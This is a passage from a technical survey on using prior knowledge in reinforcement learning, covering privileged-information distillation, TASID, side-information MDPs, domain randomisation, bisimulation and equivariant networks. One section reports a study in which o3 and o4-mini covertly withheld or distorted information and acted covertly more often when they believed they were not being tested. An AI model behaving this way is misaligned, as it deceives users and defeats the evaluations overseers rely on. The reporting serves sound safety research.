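Average accuracy can also rise while the variety of a model's solutions falls. Robert and Qader cite an experiment by Nicolicioiu and colleagues in which self-distillation raised the share of problems that Qwen3-8B solved at the first attempt from 71.9% to 73.4%, but lowered the share it solved at least once in 16 attempts from 83.6% to 78.5%. The trained model was more reliable on problems it could already solve but had lost some of its less common ways of reaching a solution. That loss outweighs the gain if the next step is more reinforcement learning that depends on finding rare successes.

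Privileged information can still help models that reason before acting. Penaloza and colleagues also trained Qwen3 models of this kind, and these did better with privileged information on most of the tasks. Their methods kept the task reward, so a student that stopped checking its work and failed as a result would have received less reward. Most of the studies that found harm or little benefit used competition mathematics, models of at most 8 billion parameters and short training runs, and many tested only Qwen models.

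### Written rules that the model learns to apply

A safety policy is an unusual kind of privileged information because it stays the same across conversations. A rule against helping with fraud applies to every request, whereas the solution to a maths problem applies only to that problem. A student can therefore memorise the rules themselves, instead of only imitating a teacher that has access to them.

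*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan and colleagues, December 2024) describes how OpenAI trains its o-series reasoning models to use a written policy. First, a model receives a request and the relevant part of the policy, and writes out reasoning that refers to the rules before it answers. A second model, which also has the policy, grades these examples and discards the poor ones. The trainers then remove the policy from the prompt and train the model to produce the same reasoning and answer from the request alone. Reinforcement learning follows, with the reward supplied by a grading model that has access to the policy. This grader is given the answer but not the reasoning, so that training does not directly reward reasoning that merely looks good.

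The trained model can recall a rule and apply it to a request, whereas a model trained in the usual way has to infer the rules from many examples of acceptable and unacceptable answers. This may also make the model's decisions easier to follow, because a person can look up the rule named in its reasoning, although that reasoning may not be what determines the answer. If the company changes its policy, the model needs new training, while a policy in the prompt can be changed at once.

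Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI gave the method a harder test in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, September 2025). They wrote a short set of principles against covert action and strategic deception, and used deliberative alignment to train two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, on them. They then looked for covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information that mattered to the task, in 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. These differed from the training situations, so the test also measured generalisation. The rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

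A thirtyfold reduction, measured in unfamiliar situations, is a much larger effect than any in the experiments on mathematics. Some of the behaviour remained, however, including serious cases. The training only partly worked on models that Schoen and colleagues had first given hidden goals. Comparing rates before and after training also doesn't separate the effect of the written principles from the effect of practice on situations where deception is tempting.

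The larger problem is that the models often recognised the tests, and their written reasoning sometimes stated that they were probably being evaluated for honesty. Schoen and colleagues altered this reasoning so that it did or did not identify the situation as a test. The models acted covertly less often when they believed they were being tested and more often when they did not. The researchers therefore could not rule out that better recognition of tests explained part of the reduction. A model that had learned only to spot evaluations would score close to zero for covert action, as would one that had learned the principles, but it would behave differently with real users.

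## Prior knowledge of how the environment behaves

A robot that has to find a room in an unfamiliar building could learn the way by trial and error, but it would first have to explore much of the building. A floor plan would save most of that work by showing which rooms connect, though not what a corridor looks like through the robot's camera or how often the wheels slip. Much of what designers know about an environment similarly narrows down the transition probabilities without giving their exact values.

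In *Provably Sample-Efficient RL with Side Information about Latent Dynamics*, Liu, Misra and colleagues (2022) introduced TASID, an algorithm that uses a building's floor plan to learn how to act on camera images. They proved that the number of attempts it needs does not depend on how many places the building contains.

### A map and an unreliable robot

The robot receives only images, and its state, such as its position and heading in the building, is hidden. Each image is assumed to come from only one state, so a perfect decoder from images to states exists, but the robot does not have it. If two corridors looked exactly alike, the same image could come from two states, and the problem would become a harder POMDP.

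The map, or "abstract simulator", lists the states, the actions, the rewards, the starting state and the one state to which each action leads. Real robots are less predictable, so Liu and colleagues assume that the building is an η-perturbation of the map. When the robot orders action $a$ in state $s$, the environment may carry out some other action $a'$ instead, with unknown probability $\xi(a' \mid s,a)$:

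$$T'(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{a'} T(s' \mid s,a')\,\xi(a' \mid s,a), \qquad \xi(a \mid s,a) \ge 1-\eta$$

Here $T$ gives the transitions on the map and $T'$ gives those in the building. With η = 0.1, a robot that chooses "forward" moves forward at least nine times in ten, and otherwise does what another action would have produced, such as turning left. The rewards change in the same way.

This definition allows for occasional failures, such as slipping on the floor, but not for errors in the map. If the map shows a locked door as open, every attempt to go through it fails, rather than one in ten, and there is no theoretical guarantee.

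### Planning for the worst noise

TASID first calculates a policy on the map alone, before the robot moves. The calculation starts at the last step and works backwards. With $h$ as the step number and $s'$ as the next state on the map, it computes

$$\tilde{Q}_h(s,a) = R(s,a) + \tilde{V}_{h+1}(s')$$

$$\tilde{V}_h(s) = (1-\eta)\,q_{\text{best}} + \eta\, q_{\text{worst}}$$

where $q_{\text{best}}$ and $q_{\text{worst}}$ are the largest and smallest $\tilde{Q}$ of any action in state $s$ at that step. The second line assumes that the best action succeeds with probability $1-\eta$ and that the worst available action happens otherwise. In each state the policy picks the action with the largest $\tilde{Q}$. Liu and colleagues prove that no other policy has a higher value under the worst noise that η permits, and call it the robust policy.

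Suppose reaching the goal earns 1 point, entering lava loses 1 point and ends the attempt, and every other step loses 0.01. A short route to the goal takes three steps beside the lava, and a detour away from the lava takes ten. Without noise, the short route scores 0.98 and the detour 0.91. With η = 0.1, the last state on the short route is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.80. The state before it is worth 0.9 × (0.80 − 0.01) − 0.1 = 0.61, and the start is worth 0.44. If the worst slip on the detour only wastes a step, the detour is worth about 0.90, so the robust policy takes the detour.

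### Locating the robot from its movements

The robot can't use this policy until it knows where it is. TASID works out the robot's position without learning what every place looks like. On a deterministic map, the position depends only on the starting point and the actions that really happened, which Liu and colleagues call shadow actions. If the command is "forward" but the robot's view swings to the left, the shadow action is "turn left".

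TASID learns to recognise shadow actions one step at a time. To collect data for step $h$, the robot follows its current policy up to that step, then takes one random action and records the images before and after. After enough attempts, a model learns to predict the action from the two images. From then on, the robot takes the action the model rates most probable as the shadow action, traces the whole sequence of shadow actions on the map and looks up the robust policy's action for the place where the sequence ends.

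The training data contain errors, because the recorded action is the one the robot ordered and not always the one that happened. This is where the limit on η comes in. An action that explains the change on the map is more probable, given the two images, than any action that doesn't, by a margin of at least

$$\frac{1-2\eta}{|A|}$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions. With five actions the margin is 0.16 for η = 0.1 and 0.04 for η = 0.4. At η = 0.5 it disappears, and the model may no longer be able to tell which action happened.

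The robot practises only where its own policy takes it (plus one random action), so it never has to learn to recognise rooms it doesn't need. But one wrong shadow action can put the robot in the wrong place on the map, and the procedure has no step designed to correct this afterwards.

### The guarantee and its price

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the finished policy scores within $\varepsilon$ of the robust policy with a perfect decoder. The number of episodes is of the order

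$$\frac{H^4\,|A|^3\,\ln(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{\varepsilon\,(1-2\eta)^2}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of models from which the algorithm chooses. (The main text has $H^3$, which the appendix corrects.) Doubling the length of the task multiplies this bound by 16, and so does raising η from 0.1 to 0.4. The number of places does not appear, and neither does the number of possible images.

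A larger building may still need a richer $\mathcal{F}$ if its rooms look more varied. The backward calculation goes through every state on the map, so computing time also grows, even though the number of real attempts does not.

Liu and colleagues get this result partly by choosing an easier target than the best possible policy. Suppose the real noise in the lava example only makes the robot pause for a step. The short route would then score about 0.98, but TASID would still target the detour, which scores 0.90. The guarantee also depends on a known starting state. An extension allows several starting states, but the bound grows with their number, and the robot must be able to tell them apart by how they respond to its actions.

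### Tests on a lock and a grid

Liu and colleagues tested TASID on a "combination lock" with ten actions at each step. The agent is on a safe track, on a risky track or in a dead end it can never leave. On the safe track a wrong action only moves it to the risky one, but on the risky track eight of the ten actions lead to the dead end. Finishing on the risky track earns 10 points and finishing on the safe track earns 9.5, minus small penalties along the way. Because η is 0.1, the robust policy chooses actions meant to keep the agent on the safe track.

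If we ignore the noise, an agent that acts at random has about a 0.5% chance of finishing a 5-step lock on the safe track. For a 40-step lock, the chance is below one in a thousand trillion. The table gives the median number of episodes, over five runs, needed to reach 95% of the robust policy's value. A dash means the median run had not succeeded after 500,000 episodes. PPO is a standard algorithm for training policies, and the exploration bonus adds reward for reaching unfamiliar observations.

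| Method | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TASID, with the map | 10,000 | 11,000 | 48,000 | 393,000 |
| PPO | 6,000 | – | – | – |
| PPO with exploration bonus | 7,000 | 14,000 | 90,000 | – |
| PPO, pre-trained on random variants | 6,000 | – | – | – |
| PPO with both | 3,000 | 90,000 | – | – |

The map did not speed up learning on the shortest lock, where TASID was the slowest method. At 10 steps TASID had a small lead, but two of its five runs failed. Its advantage was clear from 20 steps, and at 40 it was the only method that worked. TASID's exact figures are less precise than they look, because it needs a fixed budget of episodes in advance and Liu and colleagues tried only four budgets between 10,000 and 400,000.

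None of the other methods received the map, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the map and TASID. It doesn't show whether another algorithm could have used the same map equally well.

The second test used a small grid with lava, a short route and a safer detour. The agent saw only the 7 by 7 squares in front of it, as a noisy image of 56 by 56 pixels. After 500,000 episodes, TASID performed about as the theory predicts for η up to 0.4. At 0.5, where the theory gives no useful guarantee, it still did better than random movement.

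Liu and colleagues then raised the height of the grid from 10 squares to 100, which multiplied the number of states by ten, and found no significant drop in performance. This test favours the method because the added squares changed neither the best route nor its length. In a real building, a larger floor usually means longer journeys, and the bound grows steeply with journey length. All the test environments were true η-perturbations of their maps, so the experiments don't show what happens when the map itself is wrong.

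### Places that behave alike

A rover on Mars has no data in advance on how its wheels will respond to each patch of ground, but pictures from orbit may show that two patches have similar soil. In *Efficient learning and planning using spatial side information*, Thangeda (2020) uses the term "side information" for knowledge like this, which indicates a relationship between unknown quantities without giving any of their values.

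Ornik, Fu and colleagues (2018), in *Expedited Learning in MDPs with Side Information*, use such relationships to learn about several places from each experience. To compare two places, they match the directions at each, so that north of one corresponds to north of the other. They define the distance $d$ as the largest difference between matching transition probabilities, over all actions. The designer doesn't know the distances but supplies an upper limit for each.

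When the rover tries an action, the algorithm adds the outcome to its records for every place, with a weight that falls with distance:

$$w(d) = (1-d)^n$$

With $n = 5$, a place at distance 0.1 gets 59% of a sample and one at distance 0.5 gets 3%. A larger $n$ makes the estimates more cautious and slows learning.

Prior knowledge can greatly reduce the number of trials an agent needs. By a standard bound, estimating one transition probability to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 185 trials, so a grid of 100 squares with four actions in each would need 74,000. If the agent knew in advance which squares behaved identically, and they fell into groups of ten, it would need only 7,400.

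If every borrowed sample comes from within distance 0.1, borrowing adds an error of at most 0.1. Ornik and colleagues also give a limit that holds for any set of distances, $1 - |S|^{-1/n}$, where $|S|$ is the number of places, but it is much less useful. For 100 places and $n = 10$, it is 0.37. With $n = 100$ it falls to 0.045, but a place at distance 0.1 then receives less than 1/30,000 of each sample, so almost nothing is shared. The derivation also treats the frequencies observed at each place as exact, which is a strong assumption for a method meant to work with few samples.

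A wrong limit can leave a lasting error in an estimate. Suppose the designer believes that rock and sand differ by at most 0.05, but the true difference is 0.6. With $n = 5$, each trial on sand counts as 77% of a trial on rock. In the version that Ornik and colleagues analyse, an estimate stops changing once it has enough samples, so the rover could treat rock as "known" without having driven on it. The mistake can't be detected from Ornik and colleagues' guarantee, which is that the policy is nearly optimal for the estimated probabilities, and those may be wrong.

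In their simulations, a rover that shared samples reached its goal significantly faster. *Expedited Online Learning With Spatial Side Information* (2023) extends the approach to data from the rover's own sensors and a companion aircraft. It proves that the agent finds a nearly optimal policy, in the same sense, within a polynomial number of steps and stays safe while exploring. The method relies on the supposed similarity of unvisited ground to visited ground, so that safety presumably depends on the limits being right.

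Sometimes one step gives exact information about other states, for example when a symmetry turns one observed transition into several. Mansour, Sekhari and Sridharan, in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback Graphs*, represent this as a graph that links each state-action pair to the others for which a step also provides a sample. The bound on lost reward then depends mainly on the size of the largest part of the graph without loops, rather than on the total number of state-action pairs. If the rover's 100 squares had five types of soil, and a trial on one square gave a valid sample for the same action on all squares of that type, the relevant number would fall from 400 to 20.

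### Patients, contexts and smoothness

The same idea applies to whole tasks. A doctor treats each new patient with some knowledge of how earlier patients responded. Learning from one patient at a time provides too little data, while pooling everyone's data mixes in patients who respond differently. Modi, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information*, treat each patient as a separate MDP with a known context, such as laboratory results, and assume that similar contexts mean similar MDPs:

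$$\big\| p^{c_1}(\cdot \mid s,a) - p^{c_2}(\cdot \mid s,a) \big\|_1 \le L_p\, \phi(c_1, c_2)$$

Here $\phi$ is the distance between two contexts, and $L_p$ limits how fast the transition probabilities can change between them. A similar condition with a constant $L_r$ applies to rewards. The designer has to know the distance measure and both constants.

Their algorithm, Cover-Rmax, divides the contexts into small balls and treats all patients in a ball as the same. Within each ball, it assumes that any state it has rarely visited pays the maximum reward. The agent therefore goes there, and either earns a good reward or learns that the assumption was wrong. The radius of a ball is

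$$r_0 = \min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{8 H L_p},\; \frac{\varepsilon}{8 L_r}\right)$$

and the number of episodes in which the policy is more than $\varepsilon$ below the best for that patient is at most of the order

$$\frac{N H^2 |S||A|}{\varepsilon^3}\left(|S| + \ln\frac{N|S||A|}{\delta}\,\ln\frac{N}{\delta}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of balls. The patients can arrive in any order, even the least helpful one.

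$N$ can be very large. For example, with episodes of 10 steps, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and both constants equal to 1, $r_0$ is 0.00125. If the context is one number between 0 and 1, 400 balls cover the range. With two such numbers the count is about 160,000, and with three it is about 64 million, so grouping patients by a few laboratory values would produce more groups than any hospital has patients.

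Modi and colleagues show that any algorithm with a guarantee of this kind can be made to take a number of poor episodes proportional to the number of balls, though the balls in their proof are a somewhat different size. They place difficult MDPs at points in the context space, far enough apart that smoothness allows each to have a different best action. Experience at one point then gives no information about the best action at another.

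Stronger prior knowledge avoids this problem. Modi and colleagues also consider patients whose responses are mixtures of a few basic patterns, where the context gives the mixture. Suppose a treatment works with probability 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 under three patterns. For a patient who is 50% the first, 30% the second and 20% the third, it works with probability 0.45 + 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.62. The agent has to learn only the three patterns, and every patient provides information about them. Modi and colleagues' algorithm for this case needs far fewer samples, but someone has to know each patient's mixture beforehand, which is much more than a set of laboratory results.

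### Correcting a simulator with a few real samples

A designer may also have a complete simulator, a small set of recordings from the real environment, and some idea of how far apart the two can be. Awad, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Transfer Learning with Side Information*, combine these to estimate the real transition probabilities. Their method picks the probabilities that best fit the recordings, among those that the designer's knowledge allows. They consider four kinds of knowledge:

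| What the designer knows | Example |
|---|---|
| A limit on the distance between simulated and real probabilities | Friction and payload vary only within known ranges |
| A limit on the difference in the average of some feature | Average speed is similar |
| A limit on how many times likelier an outcome can be in reality | The limit comes from earlier paired samples |
| Which parameters the two environments share | Same joints, different motors |

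Suppose an action in the simulator leads to state A with probability 0.8 and to state B with probability 0.2. In five real trials, the action leads to A twice and to B three times. The trials alone suggest probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. If the designer knows that neither real probability can differ from the simulator's by more than 0.1, the estimates become 0.7 and 0.3. This is a big improvement if the limit is right and the trials were unlucky.

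If the designer's limit is wrong and the true probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6, the estimates stay at 0.7 and 0.3 even after a million trials. Without this side information, the estimates would have approached the true values. The proof that the method's estimates converge to the true probabilities assumes that the designer's limits do not exclude them.

The method then calculates a policy for its estimate. It can also allow for remaining errors by choosing the policy with the best worst-case value over all transition probabilities within a fixed distance of the estimate. Earlier robust methods centred this set of probabilities on the simulator. If the real environment is far from the simulator, the set must be large enough to include it, and the policy must then guard against many environments that are nothing like the real one. Centring the set on a more accurate estimate allows it to be smaller,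 so the policy can be less cautious.

If $\delta_n$ is the largest error in the estimated probabilities, measured as total variation distance, the policy's worst-case value is below the best possible by at most

$$\frac{4\,\delta_n}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

for rewards between 0 and 1. This shows that better estimates help in proportion, but the number itself is rarely useful. With $\gamma = 0.99$ no policy can earn more than 100, and the bound is already 100 when $\delta_n$ is 0.0025. For shared parameters, Awad and colleagues also prove that the loss shrinks as $\sqrt{d_0/n}$, where $d_0$ is the number of parameters that differ and $n$ the number of real samples for each state and action. Without that knowledge, the total number of parameters takes the place of $d_0$. In their test with CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the numbers were two and four, so the same bound needs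 half as many samples.

Awad and colleagues tested the method on six small tasks, including the taxi problem, and averaged the results over 20 runs. In CartPole, the policy that used side information was clearly better than the one based on recordings alone, even when both policies used the simulator's probabilities for actions that had no recordings. The best variant, which had a separate limit for every outcome, also beat the rival methods. The policy built around the simulator with an enlarged set did poorly, as expected from the argument about caution.

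But the experimenters calculated the limits from the true difference between the two environments, which a designer in practice would not know. The best-performing variant capped each estimated probability at the sum of its true values in the simulated and real environments, which ruled out outcomes that happen in neither. The results show how much exact limits help. Limits based on guesswork would be looser, and so less helpful, or sometimes wrong.

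### Telling the agent the context or hiding it

Often a designer has no recordings from the real environment and knows only the range of conditions that the agent may meet. There are two common ways to use that range in training. The policy can receive the context, such as the friction of the floor, as an additional input. Or the simulator can vary the context from one attempt to the next without revealing it to the policy. This is called domain randomisation, and it includes the random textures and camera positions that Pinto and colleagues needed for their robot arm.

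Suppose a robot has to slide a block to a mark on a table that is equally likely to be rough or smooth. A hard push scores 1 on the rough table and 0 on the smooth one, a gentle push does the reverse, and a medium push scores 0.7 on either. A robot that knows which table it has can always score 1, while one that doesn't should always use a medium push and score 0.7. If a medium push scored 1 on both tables, knowing the table would not improve the score, and the policy would have to learn to ignore an extra input.

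The advantage depends on the context being correct. If the robot's friction sensor is wrong more than 30% of the time, a policy that relies on it scores less than 0.7, and the robot would do better without the sensor. A policy trained with equally unreliable readings would learn to ignore them and choose the medium push. But a simulator's readings are exact unless the designer adds errors, so a policy trained in one learns to rely on them completely.

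A robot with memory can also infer the context instead of being given it. If it makes ten pushes on the same table and can judge the friction from the first, it scores 0.7 on that push and 1 on each of the other nine, for a total of 9.7. It would score 10 if it knew the table from the start, and 7 if it had no memory. The four-legged robot in *RMA* similarly estimated its load and the friction of the ground from half a second of movement. In *Prospective Side Information for Latent MDPs*, Kwon, Efroni and colleagues study agents that have only partial information about the context.

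Liu and colleagues' lock experiment shows how domain randomisation can fail. Two of the PPO versions first trained for 500,000 episodes on random variants of the lock, in which the positions of the numbers in each observation changed every 100 episodes. When PPO also had the exploration bonus, this pre-training sped up learning on the shortest lock but slowed it on the 10-step lock, raising the median from 14,000 episodes to 90,000. PPO with the bonus solved the 20-step lock only without pre-training. Liu and colleagues suspect that the changing observations made the bonus misleading, because it rewards unfamiliarity.

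The policy's lack of memory may have added to the problem. After each change, the same observation could mean something different, and a policy that sees only the current observation cannot tell which arrangement applies. With random textures, by contrast, the right action stays the same, so the experiment provides little evidence about this more usual form of domain randomisation.

The designer also has to decide how often each condition appears in training, which affects safety. If 90% of the training tables are rough, always pushing hard earns 0.9 on average, more than the medium push, but fails on every smooth table. The robust methods of Liu et al. and Awad et al. would select the medium push because they optimise for the worst case rather than the average.

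### Conditions outside the training range

Awad and colleagues warn that domain randomisation can perform badly when the real environment lies outside the range of the simulated ones. Modi and colleagues' smoothness condition gives an idea of how fast performance can fall. With $L_p = 1$, a context at distance 0.1 from the nearest one in training can change the outcome of each step with a probability of up to 0.05. Over ten steps, this could alter up to 40% of episodes. That is a worst case, and many altered episodes might still end well.

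This calculation applies to a policy that behaves the same way in both contexts. A policy that takes the context as an input may behave differently in each, and the smoothness condition does not limit how differently. For example, a neural network trained on friction values from 0.2 to 0.8 can produce almost any action at 1.5. One precaution is to give the policy the nearest training value, here 0.8. The robot then acts as it would on the roughest floor it has practised on, and the limit from smoothness applies again.

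Training on more varied environments extends the range of conditions an agent can handle, but the number of environments needed grows quickly with the number of conditions that vary. The 200 training levels of a Procgen game could cover one parameter in steps of half a per cent. Spread evenly over three parameters, they would cover fewer than six values of each.

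## Known structure built into representations and networks

A designer who knows that some cases resemble one another can build the resemblance into the learner, so that it applies what it learns in one case to the others, instead of using varied training to make it practise each kind. For example, an agent that can catch a pole falling to the right should not need separate practice with a pole falling to the left. The designer can build such knowledge into the training objective, the network's weights or the way the learner divides up the state.

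### Physical assumptions as a training objective

A camera gives a robot far more numbers than most tasks require. A 16 by 16 pixel colour image contains 768 numbers, while three are enough to give a robot's position and heading on a flat floor. In *Learning Robotic Perception Through Prior Knowledge*, Jonschkowski (2018) presents a method he developed with Oliver Brock for learning to reduce such images to a few numbers. It relies on five assumptions about how robots interact with the physical world, which he calls robotic priors.

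The simplicity prior is that only a few properties matter for a task, so the designer gives the code a small, fixed number of dimensions. Each of the other four priors becomes a loss, a quantity that training reduces. Temporal coherence penalises large changes in the code from one moment to the next. Proportionality penalises differences in how much the same action changes the code on different occasions. Repeatability also penalises differences in the direction of that change when the situations are similar. Causality penalises similar codes for two situations in which the same action led to different rewards.

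The repeatability loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\, e^{-\|s_2 - s_1\|^2}\, \|\Delta s_2 - \Delta s_1\|^2 \;\middle|\; a_1 = a_2 \right]$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the codes at two moments when the robot took the same action, and $\Delta s_1$ and $\Delta s_2$ are the changes that followed. Suppose "move right" changes the code by (1, 0) on one occasion and by (0, 1) on another, so that the squared difference is 2. If the two starting codes were 0.5 apart, the exponential weight is 0.78 and the pair contributes about 1.6. If they were 3 apart, the weight is about 0.0001 and the disagreement hardly counts.

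Only the causality loss prevents the encoder from giving every image the same code, a problem Jonschkowski and colleagues noted in related methods. This loss covers just one step ahead, but together with the repeatability loss it also separates places that differ only in later rewards. If moving right leads to the goal from one place but not from another, the codes after the move must differ. The repeatability loss is then smaller if the codes before the move differ too.

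In the main test, a simulated robot had to reach one corner of a square room while seven coloured shapes moved at random over the floor and walls. The robot gained 10 points for each step in the goal area and lost 1 for running into a wall. After every 500 steps, the program relearned the code and the policy from all the data so far, up to 7,500 steps. Jonschkowski repeated the experiment ten times.

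With a code of five numbers, the robot learned to earn about 430 points per 50-step episode, which corresponds to reaching the goal in seven steps. A robot that received its true position and heading was only about one step faster. A robot that learned directly from the pixels failed, and usually turned on the spot or stood still. Two standard ways of compressing images, which use neither actions nor rewards, gave results in between.

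Jonschkowski traced the difference to how the policy generalised. His reinforcement learning algorithm treats inputs as similar if the distance between them is small. The nearest neighbours of a raw image were often views from quite different positions in which the moving shapes happened to line up, whereas the nearest neighbours of a learned code came from similar positions.

This explanation also limits the result, because a neural network trained on the raw images might have learned a better measure of similarity. The moving shapes were also unusually easy to filter out, because they matched their background in the green and blue channels and an encoder could remove them by ignoring the red channel.

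The priors are sometimes false. A robot that drives into a wall does not move in proportion to its command, and a noisy motor does not always respond to the same command in the same way. The method tolerated both in the experiments, because its losses penalise violations of the priors without forbidding them. Noise did affect the learned code in a second task, where the robot controlled a red slot car while a green one moved at random. At the same speed, the red car sometimes came off the track and sometimes didn't, partly by chance, but the causality loss still penalised similar codes for the two outcomes. A two-dimensional code tracked only the red car, while a five-dimensional one also recorded the position of the irrelevant green car, which provided another way to tell the outcomes apart.

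Later evaluations of robotic priors were more cautious. *Unsupervised state representation learning with robotic priors* (2017) tested them with larger colour images, distractors and domain randomisation, and found both potential and limitations in realistic environments. The review *Unsupervised Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that they work efficiently on simple robotics tasks but generalise poorly.

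### Merging states that have the same future

Bisimulation defines when two states are similar enough to share a representation. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads with the same probability to each group of bisimilar states. This definition is circular, but a simple procedure finds the groups in a known MDP with finitely many states. It first groups states whose rewards match for every action. It then splits any group whose members have different probabilities of reaching some group under the same action, and repeats until no group splits.

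Suppose the taxi's state includes the hour of the day, but the hour affects neither rewards nor movement. Bisimulation then merges the 24 versions of each state that differ only in the hour. It does not merge a passenger waiting at Red for a trip to Green with one waiting at Red for a trip to Blue, because dropping the passenger off at Green earns 20 points on the first trip and loses 10 on the second. The taxi should drive to Red in both cases, so bisimulation keeps more states separate than the taxi needs to choose good moves, but it preserves the value of each state.

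Exact bisimulation is fragile, because a reward difference of 0.001 is enough to keep two states apart. A distance solves this problem. If each action has only one possible outcome, the distance is

$$d(s,t) = \max_a \Big[\, |R(s,a) - R(t,a)| + \gamma\, d(s_a, t_a) \Big]$$

where $s_a$ and $t_a$ are the states to which action $a$ leads from $s$ and $t$. The best achievable values of two states can never differ by more than $d$. If the rewards differ by 0.01 at every step and $\gamma = 0.99$, the distance is 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, so small differences that persist can matter a great deal.

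To use this as an auxiliary loss, a designer trains the encoder so that the distance between the codes of two images matches an estimate of $d$, computed from observed rewards and the codes of the next images. This works poorly when rewards are rare. Until the agent earns its first reward, every observed reward is zero, so every estimated distance can also be zero, and the loss then pushes the encoder to give all images the same code. Robotic priors have the same weakness, because the causality loss needs pairs of different rewards. In Jonschkowski's room, the goal area covered about 9% of the floor and collisions also gave signals, so a robot moving at random would soon have found such pairs.

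### Mirror images and MDP homomorphisms

In the cart-pole task, the agent can push the cart left or right, and the state has four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Reversing the sign of all four gives the mirror-image state. The two states are equivalent only if the actions are swapped as well. They are not bisimilar, because pushing right may keep a right-leaning pole from falling but will make a left-leaning pole fall.

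An MDP homomorphism allows for this. It is a mapping from an MDP to a smaller one, with a function $\sigma$ for states and a function $\alpha_s$ for actions that may depend on the state. It must satisfy

$$\bar R(\sigma(s), \alpha_s(a)) = R(s,a)$$

$$\bar T(\sigma(s') \mid \sigma(s), \alpha_s(a)) = \sum_{s'':\, \sigma(s'') = \sigma(s')} T(s'' \mid s,a)$$

where the bars denote the smaller MDP. The first condition preserves rewards. The second sets the probability of reaching a merged state equal to the total probability of reaching any of its members. For cart-pole, $\sigma$ can replace each left-leaning state with its mirror image, and $\alpha_s$ then swaps the two pushes. An optimal policy for the smaller MDP, translated back, is also optimal for the original.

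van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020), in *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, build this equivalence into a neural network. If $L$ mirrors the state and $K$ swaps the actions, the policy must satisfy $\pi(L[s]) = K\pi(s)$. A function whose output changes in this matching way is called equivariant. If the output stays the same when the input changes, as the value of a mirrored state does, the function is invariant.

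Stacking equivariant layers gives an equivariant network, so the designer only needs to constrain each layer. An arbitrary weight matrix $W$ becomes equivariant by averaging over the set $G$ of transformations:

$$S(W) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} K_g^{-1}\, W L_g$$

For a layer that turns the four numbers into one score for pushing left and one for pushing right, averaging makes the weights for "right" the negatives of those for "left", so only four of the eight weights remain free. If the pole's angle had a weight of −1 for "left" and 3 for "right", averaging changes these to −2 and 2. A pole at an angle of 0.1 then adds −0.2 to the score for "left" and 0.2 to that for "right", and a pole at −0.1 does the reverse. The program averages once to find the set of allowed matrices, and training then searches only within that set.

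Van der Pol and colleagues tested the idea on cart-pole (25 runs), a small pursuit game with four rotations (20 runs), and the video game *Pong* with a top-to-bottom reflection (15 runs). They tuned the learning rate for every network and kept the number of trainable weights roughly equal. The equivariant networks learned fastest in all three tasks. In *Pong* they also beat two methods that gave an ordinary network mirrored images. Their advantage was much smaller on a fourth game, *Breakout*.

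Building a network from a restricted set of matrices could change how it learns, whatever the restriction. To check this, van der Pol and colleagues compared networks built from symmetric matrices with networks built from random matrices and from matrices chosen to be non-symmetric. The symmetric networks performed best, but on cart-pole and *Pong* the non-symmetric networks learned faster than the random ones. The experiments support the use of symmetry, but this last result is unexplained, and the effect of the restriction on training is not fully understood.

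### Rotations in robot manipulation

Picking up objects from a table has rotational symmetry. If someone turns the whole scene by 45 degrees, the correct horizontal movement of the robot's gripper turns by 45 degrees too, while the correct change in height stays the same. *SO(2)-Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Walters and Platt, 2022) proves that if rotation doesn't affect rewards and transitions, it doesn't affect the optimal action-values either, and the optimal policy rotates with the scene. (SO(2) is the mathematical name for the set of all rotations in a plane.) The proof rests on the equation that defines the optimal values, which stays the same when every state and action in it is rotated. Since this equation has only one solution, the values before and after rotation must be equal.

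Their networks approximate the full set of rotations with four or eight equal turns. In the first experiment, a version of Q-learning with four turns trained on three simulated tasks: pulling blocks together, picking up objects and opening a drawer. Each run began with 100 episodes of expert demonstrations. The baselines were an ordinary convolutional network with 3.9 million weights, compared with 2.6 million in the equivariant network, two versions that trained on randomly cropped or shifted images, and one with an extra loss that gave altered copies of an image similar codes. The equivariant network learned faster and reached a higher return on all three tasks.

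The second experiment used an actor-critic method with eight rotations and only 20 demonstration episodes. For all the methods, the program also stored four randomly rotated copies of every new step, so the ordinary networks received the same knowledge through the data. Even so, none of them learned object picking or drawer opening, and only one learned block pulling. On four harder tasks, every method was also trained to imitate the demonstrations, but only the equivariant network solved the last three.

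This comparison is stronger than one in which only the new method is given the symmetry. It suggests that building the symmetry into the weights makes better use of that knowledge than adding rotated examples, because an ordinary network has to learn the symmetry as well as the task. But each curve averages only four runs. The actor-critic experiments also ran for a fixed amount of training, so more data might still have helped the networks that "could not learn".

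A further test measured generalisation by training on objects in one fixed orientation, without storing rotated copies, and testing on objects in random orientations. The equivariant network succeeded and all the baselines failed. The design nearly guarantees this result, at least for the rotations built into the network, so the test mainly confirms that the construction works.

The guarantee depends on the camera view. Wang and colleagues used depth images from directly above, centred on the gripper. With a camera at the side of the table, rotating the image no longer corresponds to rotating the scene. A visible robot arm causes a similar problem, because the arm does not turn with the objects.

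### Dividing the state into parts

Symmetry lets an agent reuse experience across whole situations, while factoring lets it reuse experience of one part of a situation when other parts vary. Suppose a factory has ten machines, each either working or broken, and a manager can take five actions. The factory then has $2^{10}$ = 1,024 possible states. A full table of transition probabilities needs 1,023 free numbers for each state and action, or 1,024 × 5 × 1,023 = 5,237,760.

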